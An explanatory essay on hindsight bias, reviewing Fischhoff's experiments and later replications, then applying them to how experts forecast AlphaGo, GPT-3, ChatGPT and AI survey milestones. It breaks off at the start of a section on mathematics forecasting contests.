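# Hindsight bias and the retrospective obviousness of AI advances

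## What hindsight bias is and how it is measured

Suppose that in 2019 a lawyer estimated a 10% chance that a computer program would pass a bar exam within five years. After a program passes one, the lawyer remembers having estimated about 50%, and adds that anyone who followed the field could have predicted it.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened than one did, or would have, beforehand. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers that feature it, on subjects including medical diagnosis, auditing, sport and terrorist attacks. In artificial intelligence, the bias contributes to what may be called retrospective obviousness, the impression that an advance was bound to come and that every informed person expected it.

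Three terms come up often in this area. A probability forecast is a person's estimate of how likely an event is, given as a number from 0 to 100%. About one in ten of the events that a reliable forecaster puts at 10% will happen. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scored answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

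### Learning from an outcome and misjudging the past

Hindsight bias is easy to mistake for ordinary learning, because people do know more after an outcome than before it. Roese and Vohs distinguish the two by the moment to which a person applies the new knowledge. In their example, a physician finds nothing in an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows an unmistakable tumor, the patient sues, and a second physician testifies that the first should have spotted it. It is sound to use the later X-ray to plan the patient's treatment, but using it to decide what the first physician could have seen is hindsight bias.

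The lawyer's case works the same way. A program's success is a good reason to expect more of the next program, but it is at best weak evidence that 10% was a bad forecast in 2019, and it is no evidence that the lawyer had said 50%.

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives a simple numerical example of sound learning. An urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and puts it back four times, getting two of each color. The chance that the fifth ball will be blue is then 50%. The fifth ball is blue, so the estimate for blue should rise, to 4/7 (about 57%) if every proportion was equally likely at the start. Hindsight bias would be claiming that the estimate was already 57% before the fifth draw.

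A higher probability estimate after the event does not prove bias, and most events that people argue about have no known probability to compare it with. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that helped open the field, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff remarks that nobody can refute the claim that a thermonuclear war in the 1960s had a 7% chance of happening, or a 98.6% chance. Only 100% is ruled out, because the war did not happen. Researchers therefore ask people what they said beforehand, or what someone ignorant of the outcome would say, and compare the replies with the estimates people actually gave without knowing the outcome.

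### The two experimental designs

The memory design compares a person's original answer with her later recollection of it. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the number of keys on a piano. A participant first guesses 50 and later learns that the answer is 88. When the experimenter asks her to recall her original guess, she says 80, which is 30 keys closer to the correct answer than her actual guess.

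Forgetting alone could make participants misremember their guesses, so the design includes control questions whose answers they never learn. Recall errors on those questions go in both directions, but on questions whose answers participants have learned, the errors tend toward the correct answer. Researchers can measure how often recalled guesses shift toward the correct answer, and by how much.

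The hypothetical design requires no earlier forecast. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to two groups and tells only one group the outcome. The informed group answers as though it did not know the outcome, while the other group answers without knowing it. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the bias. In the piano example, informed people say they would have guessed about 80 keys, while uninformed people guess about 50.

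Each design has a limitation that matters for AI. The memory design requires a dated record of what a person predicted, and most people who now say they expected language models to succeed never wrote a forecast down. Researchers can use the hypothetical design with those people, but it compares averages, so it cannot show that any particular person is misjudging the past.

### Fischhoff's experiments of 1975

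Fischhoff used an early form of the hypothetical design. He chose cases that his readers were unlikely to know: a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two patients in psychotherapy. Students at two Israeli universities read a description of about 150 words. One group read only the description, while each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different one of four possible endings as true, so three of those groups read a false ending. Based on the passage, everyone then divided 100% among the four endings and rated how relevant each fact was.

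Students who did not know the ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, which did not happen, the average rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students told that it had. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them students who were told an ending rated it as more probable than students who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points (range 3.6 to 23.4). False endings raised the estimates as much as true ones, so the students cannot simply have been picking up clues to the real result.

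Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the British victory, the odds rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3, a factor of 2.6. The average factor over all 24 endings was 1.96, so learning that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. The factor was larger for endings that had looked unlikely, which suggests that the bias may be stronger for surprising events. Part of that pattern may be arithmetic, though, because the factor is calculated by dividing by the earlier odds, and an estimate that is low by chance will inflate it.

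Fischhoff named the tendency "creeping determinism". The word "creeping" fits because only 2.1% of the students who knew an ending gave it a probability of 100%. Most thought that events could have gone otherwise, but considered this less likely than the uninformed students did.

The ending students read also affected how relevant they found the facts in the Nepal passage. One fact that could help explain a British victory was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those given no ending.

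Fischhoff's *Hindsight* (1974), a plainer account of the same research, compares this with a news story from that year. The Oregon State Penitentiary had given an overnight pass to a model inmate serving a life sentence, and he absconded. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now," showed that he could not be trusted. If he had come back the next morning, the same good behavior in prison would have counted in favor of the warden's decision.

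Fischhoff conceded that these results do not yet show an error, since students who learn how a colonial war ended may have learned something about colonial wars. His next two experiments tested for error by using tasks whose right answer was what uninformed students say. In the second experiment, 80 new students read the passages with their endings and had to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. In the third, 94 students had to predict other students' answers, and those who knew an ending had to predict for students who did not know it.

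| Experiment | Task for those who knew the ending | Comparisons in which the ending gained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge how likely the ending was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| 2 | Answer as if ignorant of it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| 3 | Answer as other, ignorant students would | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

The instruction to ignore the ending barely reduced its influence, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The third experiment is perhaps the most relevant to old AI forecasts. Like those students, someone who reads a cautious 2018 prediction today has to imagine what a reasonable person thought before knowing what came next, and will tend to credit that person with too much insight.

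The second experiment was also the weakest statistically. Each group had between 15 and 21 people, and the Nepal story hardly produced the effect. Students who were told that the British had won, and asked to ignore it, gave a British victory a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from the uninformed group. Those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a slightly lower probability than the uninformed group did. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error.

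*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more recent experiment that is also relevant to his conclusion that people cannot set an outcome aside. Participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.7% under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions, almost the same gap as in 1975. But participants who first judged in hindsight and then received the foresight instructions lowered their average estimate from 58.9% to 49.2%, although they still knew the outcome. Some of the bias may therefore come from how people understand the question, and clearly contrasting "how likely does it look now" with "how likely did it look then" may help them adjust.

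### Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow

Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory directly, using real events whose outcomes were not yet known. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of the trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or announcing that the trip was a success. Students did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. They did not know that they would be given a second questionnaire later.

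Between two weeks and several months after each trip, the researchers asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. Students who could not remember were asked for the figure they would have given at the time. Finally, the students marked which events they believed had occurred. This step mattered because they often disagreed with one another and with the press, and a false belief about an outcome can distort memory as well as a true one.

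In the combined analysis of 116 students, about three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to most of the events they believed had happened. For events they believed had not happened, 57% showed the expected bias of remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which is not reliably different from chance. The bias for events believed to have happened probably grew with time. It appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and in 84% after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

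The distance that memories moved could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical recalled figure for each original figure. For events that the students thought had happened it was

recalled probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability,

with both in percent. An event that a student had put at 10% came back as about 58%. For events that the students thought had not happened, the corresponding line turned an original 10% into about 13%. These are lines through medians, and at the extremes some of the medians rest on five judgments or fewer, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The separation between the two lines is the finding.

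Misremembering their forecasts made the past look less surprising to the students. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had occurred, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who forget such surprises lose a reason to forecast differently next time.

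The study has two limitations. Only about half of the students were in class for the second questionnaire, and the researchers had to reach others by post. The instructions also mixed recall with reconstruction, since they asked students who had forgotten their forecasts to work out a plausible figure. Reconstruction was still informative, because students who had never made a forecast, and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed much the same bias as those who had made one. Making a forecast therefore did little to reduce the bias in students who could no longer see it.

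### Memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability

Researchers long treated the two designs as measures of the same thing. Roese and Vohs describe three levels of hindsight bias, which build on one another.

Memory distortion is the lowest level of hindsight bias. People recall their earlier forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. For example, a researcher who gave a language model a 10% chance of reaching the human score on a benchmark might, after the model reaches it, recall having said 40%. Researchers can detect this distortion only by comparing the recalled forecast with the original record.

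Inevitability is the belief, after an event, that it had to happen. For example, someone might believe that, given enough text and computing power, a language model was always going to write working software. This is a belief about the world rather than about the speaker's own ability to predict the event. Experimenters measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "Under the given circumstances, no different outcome was possible".

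Foreseeability is the belief, after an event, that one could have predicted it or did predict it, as in "I knew in 2020 that language models would learn to program." It is a judgment about one's own ability to predict, and experimenters measure it by asking people how predictable the event was.

A person can believe that an event was inevitable without believing that it was foreseeable. Fischhoff noted that a philosophical determinist thinks every event is inevitable but may still deny that anyone could have foreseen a particular one. The levels can also move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted toward the outcome, while their ratings of inevitability and foreseeability both fell once they knew it. Roese and Vohs think that influence runs mainly downward through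 the levels, so that someone who claims to have foreseen an event will usually also think it was bound to happen, though they call the evidence for this sparse. A remark like "everyone knew this was coming" could therefore reflect a false memory, a belief that the advance was inevitable, or a claim to have foreseen it, and a test for one of these will not necessarily detect the others.

### What feeds the bias

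Roese and Vohs sort the causes into cognitive, metacognitive and motivational inputs, and tie each to a level.

The first cognitive input to hindsight bias is failed recollection. People who have learned the right answer to a question are less likely to remember their own earlier answer, and when they can't, they rebuild it. Bernstein and colleagues describe one way this can go wrong. Someone guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 meters high and then learns that it is 324. When later asked for the original guess, they start from 324, adjust downward too little, and say 200.

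Roese and Vohs give more weight to knowledge updating, in which new information strengthens whatever fits it in memory and leaves the rest inactive. They cite an experiment in which people learned that a company's stock had gone up or down, and the thoughts that then came to mind mostly fit the direction they had been told. People also learn through this kind of updating. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025) describes earlier work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, in which people who learned the true values for some objects recalled their old estimates for other objects in the same domain as more accurate than they had been. Their estimates for new objects did improve. On this view, hindsight bias is partly a side effect of memory updating without storing old versions.

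Hindsight bias also depends on how well people remember the correct answer and their own original estimate. Bernstein and colleagues report that the bias grows when participants hear the answer three times instead of once. It shrinks when a week passes between hearing the answer and trying to recall the estimate, presumably because participants have begun to forget the answer. In the Nixon study, delay increased the bias, probably because the president's visit to China stayed in the news while people forgot their forecasts. A fact such as the number of keys on a piano is easier to forget within a week. Well-known AI systems are surely more like the Nixon case.

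The last cognitive input is sensemaking, in which people build a causal story that makes the outcome seem to follow from what came before. It contributes mainly to the impression that the outcome was inevitable.

The metacognitive input is how easy or difficult thinking feels. People can take the ease of understanding an outcome as a sign that it was likely all along. The motivational inputs are the wish for an orderly, predictable world and the wish to avoid blame, and they can strengthen or weaken the bias. A disappointed person may soften the disappointment by deciding that the bad result was always likely, while a person who fears blame may insist that nobody could have predicted it. Metacognition and motivation both mainly affect foreseeability.

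Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) concluded in their research overview, *Hindsight Bias*, that no single theory explains every form of the effect, probably because several processes produce it.

### How large the effect is, and whether it replicates

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the average effect between small and moderate. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. They also found that trivia questions like the piano-key one can produce unusually large effects, and that familiarity with the task changes the size of the bias. An asymmetry in their data led them to suspect that cognitive causes matter more than motivational ones.

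Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and 252 separate effects. They reported an average d of 0.39, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. This is close to the older correlation, which converts to a d of about 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who does not about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if knowing the outcome made no difference.

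Flaws in individual studies carry over into a pooled average. In the second analysis, 83 of the 95 studies were published, and journals have tended to prefer positive results, which would push the average up. Large replications of classic experiments are a better test, but those of Fischhoff's second experiment have produced conflicting results.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's (1975) experiment with 890 participants, more than ten times the original number, and found a clear bias, with an average d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered direct replication with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. They pooled all their comparisons in an analysis they label exploratory and got a d of 0.12. The printed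 uncertainty range, 0.07 to 0.37, is not centered on 0.12, so one of those figures may be a misprint. Pinto (2024) reports another failed replication in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues. The two studies may share data, so it would be unwise to count them as separate failures.

The conflicting results should lower confidence in the size of the effect more than in its existence. Even the Brazilian estimate points in the usual direction, and an experiment of this type has to divide its participants among several endings, so each comparison uses only part of the sample. The memory design also has its own supporting evidence, which a failure of the hypothetical design doesn't weaken. But it is now harder to defend the idea that a strong, uniform bias appears whenever people read a short story with an ending. A d of 0.60 means that a person who knows the outcome gives a higher figure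 than one who doesn't about 66 times in 100, while a d of 0.12 means about 53. Nobody yet knows whether language, culture, the passages or chance explains the difference.

For AI, the most important feature of these experiments may be the passages they used. Participants read a few neutral lines about a little-known war, a subject they had little reason to care about and knew little about. People who follow AI have careers, investments and public statements at stake, and years of background knowledge they can use to explain why a result was coming. That could make their hindsight bias larger than in these experiments, but none of the experiments used AI advances as material.

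## What people expected before AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Few AI researchers filled in anything like the Nixon questionnaires before the field's best-known advances, so the evidence of what they expected is scattered across magazine articles, interviews, forum polls and a few surveys.

The date of each source matters because a forecast made before an event cannot contain hindsight about it. People interviewed a day or two afterward already know the result, but they have had little time to revise their memories to fit it. Recollections from years later are the least reliable, especially when they flatter the person giving them.

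### AlphaGo and the ten-year forecast

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the same approach did not work for Go. *Go-bot* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explained why. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 40 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring a Go position. The best Go programs did without such a formula by using Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random games from a position and favors the moves that lead to more wins.

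These three authors had helped build a leading Go program, so in July 2014 they were about as well informed as anyone. They rated the best programs as strong amateurs on the full-size board. One program had beaten a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones, and progress had slowed in the previous few years. They believed programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans but gave no date. They expected this improvement to come from adding a little Go knowledge to the random games.

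On January 27, 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil the previous October. AlphaGo kept the tree search used by the 2014 programs but added neural networks, which learn from examples. One of these networks learned to judge positions, a step the earlier programs had left out.

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) said experts had predicted it would take "at least another 10 years" for a computer to beat an elite professional. Google had an interest in making its breakthrough look unexpected, but people outside the company gave similar accounts that week. Toby Manning, who refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go players had expected computers to need "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level. Manning had also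 expected Fan to win. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi said that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

All of them already knew that Fan had lost, so these are recollections, and some may repeat a figure from the announcement. But hindsight bias would have pushed them toward claiming that they saw it coming, and they said the opposite. A bigger weakness is that the sources disagree about what was supposed to take ten years. Manning meant reaching professional level, which AlphaGo had just done, while Google meant reaching the world's elite, which did not include Fan. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* placed him between 600th and 700th in the world.

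David Levy, a chess master who had worked on game-playing programs for most of his adult life, made a more specific forecast that proved wrong. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written the month before AlphaGo's next match, he recalled telling "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach world-champion level in Go in about 2035. By his account, though, he had correctly predicted that a chess program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997. His reasoning about Go was also sensible: strong players often cannot explain why one position is better than another, so programmers had nothing to turn into rules. AlphaGo got around the problem by learning from examples of expert play that nobody had to explain.

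### Forecasts for the match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo was next due to play five games in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. Fan's defeat was public by then, but opinions still differed widely. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the three programmers from 2014, told Scientific American that AlphaGo might reach the top "within a year or two" but that he would bet on the human in March. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. The AI researcher Bart Selman told Conn that superhuman play now seemed quite likely to be within reach.

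Lee Sedol predicted on February 22 that he would beat AlphaGo 5-0 or 4-1, according to an Associated Press story that CTV News ran as *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*. He added that the result would be really hard to guess in a year or two. The story also quoted him as describing AlphaGo as "a few levels lower" than himself, but the translator later corrected this. In the revised story by Youkyung Lee (2016), he rates the program only slightly below his own level. The first version therefore makes him seem more dismissive than he was.

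On March 8, the day before the first game, Lee was less sure of a clean sweep after hearing an explanation of how AlphaGo worked. He said he might lose a game if he made a human mistake (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*). He still expected to win the match because, he said, AI would find it hard to catch up with human intuition (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*).

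Amateur players also recorded their predictions. In January, Uberdude (2016) opened the poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* on a Go forum. It now shows 113 votes, with 80 for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". One player gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning a single game, because a ratings site gave Fan about a 3% chance against Lee and AlphaGo was better than Fan. Lee's chance of winning all five games would then be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

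The arithmetic was right, but it applied to the version of AlphaGo that had played in October. Other players and the two French researchers in CNRS News pointed out that DeepMind had five more months to train it, and some of the players picked AlphaGo for that reason. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but they said the new one was much stronger. Only they could test it, so outsiders' wrong forecasts look less foolish given that they didn't know the most important fact about the match, how strong AlphaGo had become.

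AlphaGo won the match 4-1, losing only the fourth game. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called the victory a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted".

Expectations changed within days, so some surviving records are misleading evidence of foresight. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final crowd forecast of 98% for AlphaGo, but the question closed on March 12, when AlphaGo already led 2-0. At the same score, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one, or about 9% per game if the games were independent. Lee won the fourth game, so these forecasters may have become too confident in AlphaGo.

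The forum poll has a similar flaw. It shows 12 votes for the correct score of 4-1 to AlphaGo, but on the day the match ended Uberdude congratulated the "7 people who predicted it correctly". The other five people seem to have voted after the result was known.

### Reactions to move 37

The most famous moment of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which placed a stone where professionals did not play in such a position. RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* describes Lee leaving the room before returning to reply. It quotes Fan Hui's later comment: "I’ve never seen a human play this move. So beautiful."

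This is a retelling by someone who knew that AlphaGo went on to win and who called the move's cleverness "immediately apparent". Hassabis wrote on the day that AlphaGo had played several creative moves that surprised the expert commentators, but their surprise doesn't show that they understood the moves at once. The same running report described AlphaGo's 48th move in the final game as one that looked like a mistake but might have been creative. Even experts watching live could not always tell a blunder from a new idea, and knowing the final result makes it easy to forget that they were unsure.

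Five years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) still described AlphaGo as one of the more unexpected events in the history of AI. But it said people had thought Go programs were "a few more years" away, whereas Manning and others had spoken of ten. The difference may just be loose wording, though hindsight bias would also make the remembered estimate shorter.

### First reactions to GPT-3

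OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, in a research paper in late May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019. The paper was mainly about few-shot learning. When a user included a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, GPT-3 would often give a correct answer without further training.

Some well-informed readers were unimpressed. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had been a real advance because people had not known how much size helped, but "now everyone knows". The gains from few-shot learning looked small, and the post called this "about the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020". (A transformer is the type of neural network that these models use.)

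A commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted in advance for a model of that size, and suggested that without a clear answer the review was "hindsight bias". In reply, nostalgebraist said they would have expected scores to keep rising, as they had in models of 1.5 to 17 billion parameters, and models trained for a specific task to still do better. This answer was reasonable, but it came after the results. Although nostalgebraist considered the result common knowledge, another commenter admitted to having expected, "deep down", that some catch would stop the improvement. The paper moved this commenter from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up.

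In a later comment, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but took back two points. The remark about the least interesting paper was "just wrong", and there had been no established consensus that large transformers behave like small ones. Nostalgebraist followed the field closely, yet within days of the paper had formed the mistaken impression that everyone already knew this.

Most people first encountered GPT-3 in July, when OpenAI began letting selected outsiders use it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quoted the developer Arram Sabeti's comment that "playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future" as typical of social media that week. By early August, Synced (2020) had pointed to a list of GPT-3 applications that included a recipe creator, an all-purpose spreadsheet function and a tool that wrote comedy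 sketches.

The difference between May and July probably comes partly from what people had to judge the model by. Gwern (2020), in *Scaling Hypothesis*, urged readers to look at samples of the model's writing, because the paper and its benchmark graphs gave little sense of what working with the model was like. The release also surprised nostalgebraist, who had assumed that nobody would use few-shot learning in practice.

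Many researchers tried to contain the excitement about GPT-3. In *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*, deliprao admits to being one of those who put "GPT-3" and "hype" in the same tweet for that purpose. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that the hype was "way too much". The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) covered an October post in which Yann LeCun, who then held that position, called GPT-3 "not very good" at answering questions or holding a dialogue, and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". At the end of the year, Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, found some of the model's output "truly breathtaking" but advised against using it where the truth of the answer mattered.

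### Why a dated dismissal is evidence

These dismissals are useful evidence because they were written before anyone knew what would follow. LeCun's post is a counterexample to the claim that every informed person in 2020 could see where language models were heading, even if all his criticisms were correct. A dismissal can also be better evidence than a later confession of surprise, because it doesn't depend on memory.

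These remarks are easy to overinterpret, however. LeCun's remark about dialogue described the system that existed in October 2020, and a much better system two years later does not make it false. Altman was describing GPT-3's weaknesses, and he plainly did not think language models had no future. By contrast, nostalgebraist predicted in the comments that people would always prefer task-specific training to few-shot learning, and later events can count against that prediction.

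A few quotations are also weak evidence of what a typical researcher expected, because people who look for old statements about AI tend to pick the ones that have aged badly and give less attention to the cautious or accurate ones. Asking many researchers the same questions is a better way to find out.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues did this in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, starting with the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, AI Impacts reported the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third.

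| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | About 4,271 authors from two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors from six venues, at 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% |

About four in five researchers never replied, and those who did may have had unusual views. The 2023 survey also drew on four more venues than the earlier ones, although its NeurIPS and ICML respondents gave answers very similar to everyone else's where the two groups were compared. Its date is a bigger limitation. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made language models widely known, came out at the end of November 2022, before the 2023 respondents answered. Only the 2016 and 2022 surveys can show what researchers expected beforehand.

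Both surveys covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each one, some respondents gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching it. In 2016 they expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

A different team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. AI Impacts cautions that the team reworded many of the questions, and answers to such questions can change a great deal with the wording.

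In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecasts with what happened. The table gives some of his results, with the median (middle) forecast from each survey.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
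| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best human StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

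### Two readings of the same surveys

*Language models surprised us*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, concludes that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Its best survey evidence is that researchers in the second survey, in the summer of 2022, expected AI to take years to handle essays and open-ended questions, and ChatGPT could handle both within months. Forecasts made in 2021 for benchmark scores were also much too low.

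Alexander judged the 2016 survey "just right" overall. By his count, the experts expected six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside the range they had been 90% sure of was Angry Birds, which AI had still not mastered. They named the correct year for the history essay.

Both conclusions can be true because the forecasts were too late for some abilities and too early for others. Six milestones in Alexander's table arrived at least four years before the 2016 forecast, and five of those involve language or code: simple programming, two kinds of question answering, transcribing speech, and explaining the moves of a game-playing program. The milestones that were more than a year overdue in 2023 mostly involved games and laundry. In an overall grade, a five-year error on sorting algorithms and a three-year error on Angry Birds partly cancel out. Planned Obsolescence describes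 the same pattern and also calls the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, so it disagrees with Alexander less than it seems to.

The language milestones matter more than the overall grade for judging whether people expected ChatGPT. Researchers in 2016 were right about when AI would manage the essay, but it reached most of the other language milestones several years earlier than they predicted.

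The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate, and here Alexander agrees that the experts failed. He counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than they predicted and none that it reached on time or late. For eight of the nine, the experts had put the chance of AI reaching the milestone that early below 10%.

AI had already reached some of these milestones. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the typical respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. One could object that these were trick questions, since nobody expects a survey to ask when something will happen if it already has. Alexander answers with the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Those questions were fair, and the experts' median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. Still, the poker answer suggests that some respondents did not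 know what AI could already do outside their own specialty. Those respondents were poorly placed to predict the next advance, even if they now remember expecting it.

The poor forecasts in 2022 also make the good ones in 2016 look partly lucky. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no worked-out view and gave whatever delay sounded reasonable, such as six years for something hard but not impossible. If a milestone arrived in 2023, someone who said "six years" in both surveys would have been off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation. The predicted dates would have moved by six years between the surveys if researchers had always given the same delay, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The median shift was three years. Almost all the respondents in 2022 were new, so this compares two groups and is weak evidence of how any one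 person's views changed.

Wording had an even larger effect. In 2016, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2138, although Alexander notes that Grace considered the two questions equivalent. When answers depend this much on wording, a forecast that gets the year exactly right deserves only modest credit.

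The grading is also uncertain. Alexander warns that it is subjective, and his tables are not fully consistent. In the 2016 comparison, he counts AI as having learned to transcribe varied accents and to build a 3D model from a video, but in the 2022 comparison he lists both as not yet achieved. Counting both as achieved would make the 2022 forecasts look slightly worse.

### What Hofstadter and Bengio said in 2023

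Planned Obsolescence quotes two prominent researchers who said publicly, the year after ChatGPT appeared, that AI progress had surprised them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, long known for expecting slow progress, said in an interview that he had thought anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He said the acceleration had "completely caught me off guard", along with "many, many people". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap" that systems like ChatGPT represented.

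Both were looking back, so their statements are weaker evidence than a forecast from 2021 would be. Hindsight bias is unlikely to have produced them, since it makes past events seem more predictable. Both men were worried about AI, and they could have exaggerated their surprise because a warning is more persuasive from someone shocked by AI's progress. But admitting that one misjudged one's own field can hurt one's reputation, and hundreds of researchers had shown the same kind of misjudgment in the 2022 survey, before any of them had seen ChatGPT.

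## What forecasters expected of AI in mathematics

Scoring those surveys was partly a matter of opinion, since people can disagree about whether an essay is good enough. Forecasts about mathematics are easier to check because an answer to a contest problem is either right or wrong. Since 2021, several groups have recorded what share of such problems they expected AI to solve by a given date. Others have forecast when AI would win gold at the leading high school competition or help to solve one of the most famous open problems. Because these forecasts are on record, readers can compare them with what happened without relying on anyone's memory.

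### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They assigned probabilities to the possible scores instead of naming a single one, so Steinhardt could check how unlikely they had thought the actual result was.

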